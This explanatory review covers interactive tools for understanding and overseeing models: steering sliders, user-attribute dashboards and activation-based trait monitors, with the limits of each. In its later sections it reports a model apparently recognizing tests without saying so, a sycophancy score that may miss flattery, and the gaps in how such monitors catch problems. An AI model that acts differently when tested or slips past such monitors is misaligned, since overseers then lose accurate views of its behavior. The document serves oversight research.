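| Obvious words (out of 8) | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Less obvious words (out of 8) | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Effect of folder size (out of 8) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The total score was 52% higher with the full tool. Most of the gain came from words that have no natural link to a topic but still affected the classifier. Most people in both groups got no points for folder size, even though the full tool included it in every explanation. People may have learned most about the part they could edit directly, but folder size is also a harder idea.

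The test has two weaknesses. People who had used the full tool also received a list of the new classifier's important words, like the one in EluciDebug, so some of their advantage may have come from reading the list during the test. The researchers also scored only the reasons people gave, not their predictions, because some people might have guessed. The study therefore does not report how often people correctly predicted what the classifier would do.

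A better score for understanding did not always come with a better classifier. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a folder's messages that the classifier finds with the share of its choices that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1. With the limited set of words used during the session, users of the full tool reached 0.85, and people who could only label messages reached 0.77. But the labels-only group had labeled 182 messages on average, compared with 47 for the full tool's users, and when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labeled messages, the labels-only group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87.

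The experiment can't show whether immediate feedback improved understanding, because the full tool added explanations, word editing and an instant view of each edit's effect together. The labels-only classifier also updated after each label, so the experiment did not compare a fast tool with a slow one. Comparing the full tool with a version that took 30 seconds to show each edit's effect would have tested speed.

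### Judging a model by playing it

In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist who used the Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into sounds or labels. The user performs some gestures and specifies what each should produce. Training usually takes a few seconds at most, and the user then makes new gestures and hears or sees the result. The participants mostly skipped formal tests and judged their models by trying them in this way.

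The Wekinator also offers cross-validation, which trains a model on some of the examples, measures its accuracy on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. The composers never used it. On average, the students used it once per task but tried their models live 4.8 times.

The cellist built models that recognized bowing techniques, and had to try each version and rate it from 1 to 10. In four of six tasks, versions with higher cross-validation accuracy tended to get lower ratings, with correlations from −0.44 to −0.74, though some of these correlations may rest on as few as three versions. A labeling mistake in one task helps explain the pattern. The cellist had mislabeled every example of one bow position, and discovered this by playing the cello. The model had learned the wrong label easily, and cross-validation gave it a good score because the test examples contained the same mistake.

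An overseer's saved tests can have the same flaw. If the same person wrote the bot's instructions and the tests, both may leave out the same kind of customer, and a live conversation could reveal the gap.

But these musicians were going to use the models themselves, so their trials resembled real use. They could also adapt to a model's quirks, and twelve of the students changed which gestures they planned to use after a model failed or did something unexpectedly useful. An overseer is usually testing on behalf of other people and can't, for example, have customers rephrase their complaints to suit a bot. Fiebrink and colleagues also had no comparison group with slow retraining, so their study shows that people value quick trials but not how much the speed contributes.

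### How steering works

A large language model has no short list of word weights to drag. Steering offers something similar by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studies a common method called contrastive activation addition. For a customer-service bot, it would work like this:

1. Write many pairs of replies to the same messages, one granting a refund and one refusing it.
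2. Run the model on each reply and record its activations at one layer, a stage of the computation.
3. Subtract the "refuse" activations from the "grant" activations in each pair, and average the differences. The result is a direction, *v*.
4. While the model answers a new message, replace its activations *x* at that layer with *x* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength.
5. Read the answer and compare it with the unsteered one.

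Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for granted refunds and (1, 2) for refusals. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes activations of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). A positive strength should make the bot more willing to grant refunds, and a negative one less willing. A real layer has thousands of activations, 4,096 in one of the models Raj studied.

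Steering does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training. Setting *α* to zero restores the original behavior, so a slider is a suitable control.

### Changing a chatbot's estimate of its user

TalkTuner gives ordinary users controls for steering a chatbot. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which is built on Meta's open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. Beside the chat, TalkTuner shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, drawn from the model's activations. The user can pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100% or 0%, and TalkTuner then regenerates the answer.

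The researchers produced the estimates by training simple classifiers on the model's activations. (Interpretability researchers call these classifiers "probes", but they are different from an overseer's test, which is also called a probe.) The training data were conversations in which AI models played different kinds of users. On conversations held back from training, the best classifiers identified the users' assigned attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy.

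The researchers trained a second set of classifiers to supply directions for steering. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model toward two contrasting kinds of user and had GPT-4 judge which answer was meant for which. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. With directions from the first set of classifiers, it did so for only 80% to 93%, although those classifiers were slightly better at reading the attributes. The direction that best reveals a property is therefore not always the best one for changing it. The display and the control use different directions, though a user who sees "male" at 70% and pins it to 100% may think they have moved the displayed number.

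Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the estimates visible, and one with both the estimates and the controls.

Participants wanted to see the chatbot's estimates of them (6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7) and to use the controls (6.0). Seven said the display made the chatbot more transparent, although five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot inferred about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its estimates were right. That is a weak reason for trust, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give bad travel advice.

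The user study measured accuracy only for TalkTuner's estimates. After six turns of conversation, they matched what participants had said about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). Even a wrong estimate could help explain the chatbot's behavior. For example, the chatbot was suggesting dresses to one man, who saw that TalkTuner had classed him as female. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, reports that participants at a later workshop worried that some of these classifiers reflect stereotypes more than insight. That concern is reasonable, since AI models wrote the training conversations.

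Chen, Wu and colleagues report that nearly half of the participants noticed biased responses from the chatbot. One participant had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and received an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status to low. The researchers had not expected this kind of bias, and participants would probably not have found it without the controls. The study did not test whether participants could predict the chatbot's answers any better after using the controls.

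A single changed answer is weak evidence that the control had an effect, because chatbots often give different answers to the same message. Suppose a chatbot plans ten days 70% of the time and eight days 30% of the time, however the income control is set. Someone who asks once before and once after moving the control will see ten days become eight 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Regenerating the answer several times at each setting would help show whether the control made the difference.

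### Where the delay comes from

Adding a direction to a model's activations takes very little computation, so most of the wait comes from other steps. The finance company Ramp built a public steering tool called Steer on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. According to Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, the first token took 60 to 120 seconds to appear when the model had to be loaded from scratch. Restoring the model from a saved snapshot of the computer's memory cut this to between 5 and 12 seconds, but the system then had to load the user's chosen direction. A new concept takes longer because the system must first extract a direction from about 70 pairs of sentences.

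The startup wait adds little to a long session, but it could discourage a quick check. Once the model is running, the main delay is generating the answer. In the chat tool that Tan and colleagues built, a 300-token answer takes 12 seconds. At that speed, trying five slider positions on one message takes a minute, and reading the five answers might take another four or five minutes.

A steering slider can thus look like the color slider in a data-exploration tool, but the user cannot sweep it back and forth and watch the behavior change smoothly. Faster computers would shorten the time the model takes to write each answer, but not the time the user takes to read it. A tool that displayed one number, such as the probability that the bot grants the refund, could feel much more continuous, though it would hide how the rest of the answer had changed.

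### What a slider teaches

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using sliders that responded quickly. The tool split CLIP's activations into components, such as one that responded to images of women, and ranked them by their influence on a prediction. Moving a slider to −1 removed its component, and moving it to +1 doubled that component.

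Eight participants each had to correct two faults in a model. Writing on top of a picture misled it, and replacing a man with a woman shifted its prediction toward lower-status jobs. All eight corrected both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain the improvement. Several participants praised the speed and directness of the feedback.

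Participants made three of the 16 corrections without identifying the component responsible. One person fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognizing that writing in the picture was the problem. Another got the right answers, "banana" and "Berlin", by strengthening components related to bananas and cities. This corrects the answers for those pictures but leaves the model just as prone to errors caused by writing, and the same settings might make it detect bananas in pictures that have none.

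Only one of the eight understood what the slider did. Others thought it adjusted the model's weights or retrained it. Someone with that belief might expect a correction to outlast the session.

After using the sliders, six participants based their trust on how the model had responded, whereas some had earlier relied on whether an explanation sounded plausible. This is an improvement because changing a component and seeing the prediction change gives causal evidence, though only about the image they tried. Three participants worried that changing one component would affect others, and three said that correcting single cases did not guarantee a general fix. An overseer without their training might be less cautious.

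How much a user can generalize from moving a slider once depends on the kind of model. In EluciDebug, raising the weight of "Stanley" increases the evidence for hockey by the same factor each time the word appears in a message, so what a user learns from one message applies to the next. In a neural network, adding the same direction can have a large effect on one message and none on another, because later layers combine it with everything else the model has computed about the message. EluciDebug's users may have learned so much partly because their model was as simple as it looked.

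### Messages on which steering fails

Steering often works on average but fails on particular inputs. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), describes earlier findings that steering can have a negligible effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. To find out why some behaviors are harder to steer, Braun compared 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and also when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the steering direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that separation predicts how well steering works across several families of models.

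Averaging examples into one slider can work poorly when the examples disagree. Suppose the difference between granting and refusing a refund is (2, 0) for half of a bot's messages and (0, 2) for the other half. The average direction is (1, 1), which matches neither half. The bot may have two separate reasons for granting refunds, such as a faulty product and a persistent customer, and one slider can't represent both well. An overseer could find this out without testing any messages by checking how well the examples agree before building the slider.

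An overseer can easily miss failures in a few live trials. If steering has the opposite of its intended effect on 10% of messages, an overseer who tries five unrelated messages has a 59% chance of seeing no failures. Seeing the slider work each time may also raise the overseer's confidence, much as a run of good replies does.

### Side effects on other behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured what else changes when steering works. They studied 67 behaviors in three open models, including conciseness, thoroughness and refusal. On each model, 15 to 20 behaviors failed their test of whether steering reliably moved them in the intended direction. For the rest, they varied the steering strength, generated about 128,000 answers per model, and had another AI model score every answer on all 67 behaviors.

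Steering one behavior changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, across the full range of usable steering strengths. Steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, so arbitrary disturbances don't explain the side effects. But an overseer comparing two answers would probably not notice a quarter-point change, even if it affected thousands of customers.

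Many of the side effects followed one pattern, making answers either longer and more explanatory or more concise, but others would be hard to guess. On one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. An overseer who concluded from the first slider that the two behaviors increase together would wrongly predict the effect of the second. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% showed this kind of reversal.

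Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so comparing directions is not enough to predict them. Ong and colleagues forecast side effects better using how activations change between layers in ordinary, unsteered text. For the side effects predicted to be largest, their method got the direction of the change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. An overseer could use these forecasts to decide which side effects to check first.

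The exact figures depend on the AI judge. A second AI judge mostly agreed with the first, but human raters who did not know how the answers had been steered matched the first judge's ordering for only four of 15 main behaviors. The side effects may therefore look different to people.

### Checks on unseen prompts

Raj tested whether steering settings that look good still work on new questions. For four models and seven behaviors, Raj chose the layer and strength using one set of questions, then tested those fixed settings on a separate set. The settings also had to preserve the model's accuracy, to within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense.

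The effects on behavior carried over well to new questions, with a correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. Preserving other abilities was harder. With a limit of 1 point on the loss in those abilities, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did.

The low figure for the 1-point limit is probably due in part to statistical uncertainty. A setting passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit. Suppose steering turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, leaving accuracy unchanged. With 1,500 questions, the lower end of the interval would still be about 1 point below zero, so a setting could fail the strictest limit without being harmful. Settings that passed could still damage abilities outside the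 three tests, and their effects did not always carry over to free-form answers.

An overseer who thinks a slider has fixed the refund problem could use similar checks.

| What the overseer concludes | How it could be wrong | A check that could reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| The slider changed the answer | The answer varies by chance | Generate several answers at each setting, including zero |
| This direction controls refunds | Any push of that size has a similar effect | Try random directions of the same length |
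| The fix works for other customers | It fails or backfires on some messages | Fix the setting, then test new and varied messages and count the ones that got worse |
| Nothing else changed | The messages gave other behaviors no chance to appear | Include coding questions, angry customers and borderline requests, and test other abilities |
| The bot will behave this way in conversation | The test only offered a choice between two answers | Read full replies over several turns |

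The overseer has to choose the setting before running the final test. If they adjust it afterwards, they need to test it again on new messages, just as an analyst needs fresh data to check a pattern.

These checks are much slower than moving a slider. Testing 100 messages with and without steering takes 40 minutes if the computer writes one answer at a time and each takes 12 seconds, though it can write many at once. If reversals occur in 10% of messages, the chance of seeing none falls from 59% with five messages to less than 1 in 10,000 with 100, provided the messages are unrelated and the overseer can recognize a reversal.

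A tool could immediately show one steered reply and, beside it, an estimate that updates as results come in from a larger set of messages. None of these steering studies asked people to predict which messages a slider would improve or make worse, so they leave open whether moving a slider improves an overseer's predictions.

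## Interpretability dashboards that update during a conversation

An interpretability dashboard reads a model's activations and displays the result as a few labeled values, without changing the activations as a steering slider does. In a 2023 essay, *The System Model and the User Model*, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg argued that chatbots should have dashboards, as other complicated machines do. They expected the most important readings to be what the chatbot has inferred about its user and what state the chatbot itself is in. TalkTuner, by Chen and colleagues, displays the first kind. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a dashboard of the second kind and tested whether it helps people judge a chatbot. They cite the essay as evidence that dashboards communicate model behavior well, but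 the essay is a speculative argument about design, so their experiment is better evidence.

### Readings that arrive before the reply

A chatbot processes the whole conversation, including the latest message, before it writes the first token of its reply. This produces activations at the message's last token, which the model uses to begin its reply. A dashboard can read these activations immediately, so if the reply takes 12 seconds to stream, the reading could appear 12 seconds before the reply is complete. The overseer of a customer-service bot might see that the bot had become unusually agreeable before reading any of its reply.

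A dashboard reading taken as the reply begins is a forecast, and it can miss anything that changes while the model is writing. For example, the overseer still has to read the last sentence to find out whether it promises a refund.

### From activations to a trait score

The dashboard covers six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), sophistication and roboticness. Each has an opposite, such as "honest" for "sycophantic". To find the direction for empathy, Karny and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answer 40 questions under ten different instructions, five calling for empathy and five for detachment. Another AI model removed replies that did not show the intended behavior. As in steering, the direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of reply. The score for a trait is

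*s* = (*a* · *v*) ÷ ‖*v*‖²

Here *a* is the activation at the last token of the user's message, *v* is the trait direction, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. The dot product *a* · *v* multiplies the matching numbers in *a* and *v* and adds the results. If *a* is (3, 4) and *v* is (2, 0), the dot product is 6 and the squared length of *v* is 4, so *s* is 6/4, or 1.5. This means the activation extends 1.5 times the length of *v* in the direction of *v*. The 4 in *a* does not affect *s* because it lies at a right angle to *v*.

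The researchers then divided each score by the most extreme value from simulated conversations, so readings run from −1 to 1. If the highest empathy score in the simulations were 3, a score of 1.5 would appear as 0.5 on the "empathetic" side.

A circular chart shows the scores as twelve wedges, one for each trait and one for each opposite. Each wedge extends further outward as its score rises. Below it, a history panel plots one trait's score after every message. The tool also finds the trait that changed most since the previous turn, adds a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" under the user's message, and makes the matching parts of the display pulse.

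### Three versions of the panel

The 246 participants each had a ten-minute conversation with each of two chatbots. One had instructions to act as an obedient assistant. The other had instructions to be bold and opinionated and to play any character the user proposed. Nobody had a dashboard in the first conversation. In the second, a random draw decided what appeared beside the chat:

- 81 people saw only a list of the traits with definitions.
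- 85 people saw a static chart, which the tool computed from the chatbot's instructions before the conversation and never updated.
- 80 people saw the full dashboard, which updated after every message.

Before each conversation, people read the chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would express each trait, on a scale from −10 to +10. They rated the same traits again afterwards. The researchers converted these ratings to the dashboard's scale and combined the six differences into one error:

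error = √(average of (rating − score)²)

Someone who is off by 0.4 on five traits and by 1.3 on the sixth has an error of 0.64. Karny and colleagues call this "calibration error", but it measures how far people's ratings are from the scores, not how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

The study's main measure compares the ratings given after the conversation with each trait's average score over all turns. The study also makes three other comparisons. The table gives the errors from the first session, when nobody had a display.

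| Average error without a display | Assistant | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the chat, compared with the score from the instructions | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Rating after the chat, compared with the score from the instructions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Rating after the chat, compared with the average score | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rating after the chat, compared with the last score | 0.70 | 0.73 |

An error of 0.64 is more than six points on the participants' scale, and ten minutes of chatting did not bring their ratings any closer to the scores. The paper reports no simple benchmark, though, so it is hard to know how bad this error is. Someone who rated every trait zero would have an error equal to the typical size of the scores. If that was about 0.5, this person would have had a smaller error than the average participant without reading anything. A display could therefore reduce errors partly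 by showing people what size of score to expect.

### The gain from a display and from updating it

In the second session, people with a display made smaller errors on the main measure than people without one (*d* = −0.36). Here *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, and a negative value means the group named first made smaller errors. People with the updating display also made smaller errors than people with the static one (*d* = −0.32, *p* = .037).

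These gains are modest. The averages and test results from the first session imply a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a *d* of −0.36 means error fell by roughly 0.06, for example from 0.67 to 0.61. One sentence in the paper gives the average error with a display as 0.33, which would be about half the error in the first session. That figure doesn't fit the reported effect sizes, and the paper uses a participant with an error of 0.53 as an example of low error.

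Most of the benefit seems to have come from updating the display. Together, the two reported effects imply a *d* of about −0.5 for the updating display and about −0.2 for the static one, each compared with no display. With groups of this size, the static display's effect would not be significant (*p* of about .2). According to the paper's summary, both displays improved people's judgments, but the evidence that the static display improved ratings made after the conversation is weak.

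The benefit also appeared mainly with the role-play chatbot. Karny and colleagues suggest that people needed more help with it because its behavior was more changeable. That may be true, but the difference was small in their simulations, where a single message changed the role-play chatbot's scores by an average of 0.25 and the assistant's by 0.23.

People did more than copy the readings. Before the second conversation, both groups with a display could see the chart beside the prediction form, and the researchers compared their predictions with the scores on that chart. Copying the scores would have cut the error almost to zero, but it fell by roughly 0.08 (*d* = −0.49). The researchers wanted people to combine the chart with their own reading of the instructions, and people seem to have given their own reading a lot of weight. Some may also have found the chart hard to read.

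The study also suggests that a display can limit overconfidence. On a 7-point scale, people without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end of the study than at the start (*p* = .046), while people with one showed no such increase. In the 1997 debugging experiment, most people felt more confident with live feedback. A dashboard that often contradicts its user's expectations could well make that user less confident.

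However, the researchers do not report a direct test of whether the change in confidence differed between groups. A result just below the 5% significance threshold in one group and no significant change in the others does not establish such a difference. Participants' general ratings of their own ability also can't show how much confidence was justified, which would require them to state their confidence in each rating they made.

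### Fresher readings and more of them

The updating display gave people both more and fresher information. In a ten-turn conversation, the static display gave six readings, one per trait, and the updating display added 60 more. It also provided a history, alerts, and links from each score to the message behind it. People said they checked it more often (*d* = 0.68), and any of these features could have produced the gain. Karny and colleagues deliberately tested the features together to learn first whether the whole design worked.

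They did not vary delay either. The static chart was out of date, which is a different problem from being slow. One participant's static chart showed slight empathy (+0.08). When the participant began asking about retirement savings, the score fell to −0.65 and stayed low, but the chart didn't change. The participant still noticed the drop, called the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and rated its empathy −0.7. Another participant used the static chart to guide the ratings and gave almost the same ones after the conversation as before it, so for that person an outdated reading may have been worse than none.

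Researchers could separate the effect of timing from the effect of information by giving everyone the complete history of scores but showing it to half of them only after the conversation, so that everyone has the same information when rating the chatbot. If people who saw the scores during the conversation still did better, this might be because they could test their guesses about what moved the scores. One participant with the updating display seems to have done this: "I would watch it swing as I asked a new question". This person had expected an empathetic chatbot but revised the empathy rating from +0.4 to −0.4, close to the average score of −0.46.

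Removing the display before the final ratings would also help. The rating form appeared in the chat window, and people with the updating display reported using it more when they filled in the form. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from looking up the scores, which is useful but does not require a better mental model. Karny and colleagues argue that people could not read off the answer because they had to judge the whole conversation. But the form asked only for each trait's "activation level", without naming a period, and the history panel contained every score that went into the average.

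There is some evidence that people did not simply copy their ratings from the final chart. When the researchers compared ratings with the last scores, which were the ones on the chart at the end, the updating display had no significant advantage over the static one. A stronger test would have people predict, without any display, how the chatbot would respond to new messages.

### An earlier static display

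The same team had already tested a static chart with 80 people in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). Each participant wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its traits. The predictions differed significantly from the chatbot's scores for 11 of 15 trait labels. On average, participants expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than its scores indicated. Then 42 of them saw a chart of the scores, while the others saw only definitions.

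The chart had little effect on what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the two groups' finished chatbots scored similarly. People still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

The earlier study did not test whether the chart made predictions more accurate, so its result does not necessarily conflict with the 2026 result. Participants predicted the traits before they saw the chart. Afterwards, they only rated how well they thought they could predict unintended behavior, and those ratings did not differ between the groups.

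The two studies also leave the effect on trust unclear. In the earlier one, people with the chart finished with more trust in their chatbot (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7, *p* = .042), but they had started with slightly more, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. In the 2026 study, trust rose only among people without a display.

### When the score and the text disagree

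Both studies measured people's accuracy by how closely they agreed with the activation scores. One participant with the updating display asked for advice on making friends, ignored the readings, and judged the chatbot from its replies. The participant found it "very kind and empathetic" and rated its empathy +1, the maximum. The activation score for empathy was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues treat the rating as a serious misjudgment, though they acknowledge that the replies looked supportive. If the replies were in fact kind, the participant may have been right and the score wrong.

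Karny and colleagues chose activations because they may reveal things the text does not. For example, a model might put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy without the reply showing it. A hidden state matters to an overseer because of what the model might do as a result, but the experiment did not test whether chatbots with low empathy scores went on to treat people worse.

The validation of the scores doesn't settle this disagreement. The researchers had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write 100 sets of instructions for each trait, requesting levels from 1 to 10. A straight line relating the scores to the requested levels explained at least 90% of the variation for all six traits. This is a clear improvement on the earlier study, where the figure ranged from 34% for hallucination (making things up) to 90% for the best trait. Three people also rated 60 of the new instructions, and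 their ratings were within about one point of the requested level on average. But they did not rate the replies, so this check cannot show whether an ordinary reply with a low empathy score would seem cold to a reader.

A good fit to a straight line also doesn't show that zero means neutral. Suppose the average activations are (5, 1) for empathetic replies and (3, 1) for detached ones, so that *v* is (2, 0). The formula gives scores of 2.5 and 1.5, which are both positive even though one group is detached. Dividing by the simulated extremes changes the scale but does not move zero, and Karny and colleagues describe no step that does. The scores could be offset in either direction. If every empathy reading were 0.4 too low, the fit would be just as good, but a neutral chatbot would appear unempathetic. The offset would also raise or lower the participants' errors, which depend on the exact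 values.

Text length could also affect the readings. The earlier study found that shorter instructions produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. For the newer tool, the researchers used three-sentence instructions throughout and shuffled the order of messages in the simulations that set the scale. But a real conversation gets longer with every turn, so part of an apparent drift could come from the added length.

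For an overseer, false reassurance is probably more dangerous than a false alarm, because a false alarm prompts a closer look. In the simulations, messages designed to make the assistant more empathetic raised its empathy score by an average of 0.66, but messages designed to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The messages may have had little effect on the assistant, or the score may have missed its flattery. An overseer who sees a low sycophancy reading after every message can't tell which, and could become more confident with each update. Karny and colleagues also warn that a company could make its chatbot look safer by lowering the displayed value.

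Researchers could check this more directly by having people rate replies from real conversations without seeing the scores, then comparing the ratings with the scores. For a customer-service bot, they could also test whether a high sycophancy score predicts that the bot will grant a refund it should refuse. If the score predicts this only when replies are obviously flattering, the overseer could learn the same thing by reading them.

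### Activations translated into text

A trait score covers only what its designers thought to measure. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. One copy of a model learns to describe a set of activations in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), contrasts these descriptions with the complex outputs of earlier interpretability tools.

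When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model apparently recognized a test but didn't mention it. An overseer would want to know this, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently with real customers. A dashboard that shows only empathy, toxicity and four other traits couldn't display this finding.

However, training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true. A description might include a false detail and still contain enough correct information for a good reconstruction, and readers may find a fluent sentence harder to doubt than a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings from the Claude tests with independent methods. The descriptions also take longer to produce than trait scores, which need only a little arithmetic. A language model has to write each description, so an overseer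 would have to wait for it much as they would for a chatbot's reply.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants tools that inspect activations directly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. People who read only a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate, and deploy these tools.

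Noise can make tools of this kind unreliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to a different tool, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original version averaged measurements from many places in a text, and some were noisy enough to corrupt the result. The new version mostly discards the poor measurements and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

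An overseer can use an imperfect monitor to decide which conversations to read first, but should also read some that the monitor did not flag. Suppose it flags 50 of 5,000 conversations. By reading those 50, the overseer learns how many are false alarms, but not how many problems the monitor missed. If the overseer also reads 100 of the other 4,950 at random and finds no problems, the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged conversations with a problem is about 3%, so the monitor could still have missed nearly 150.
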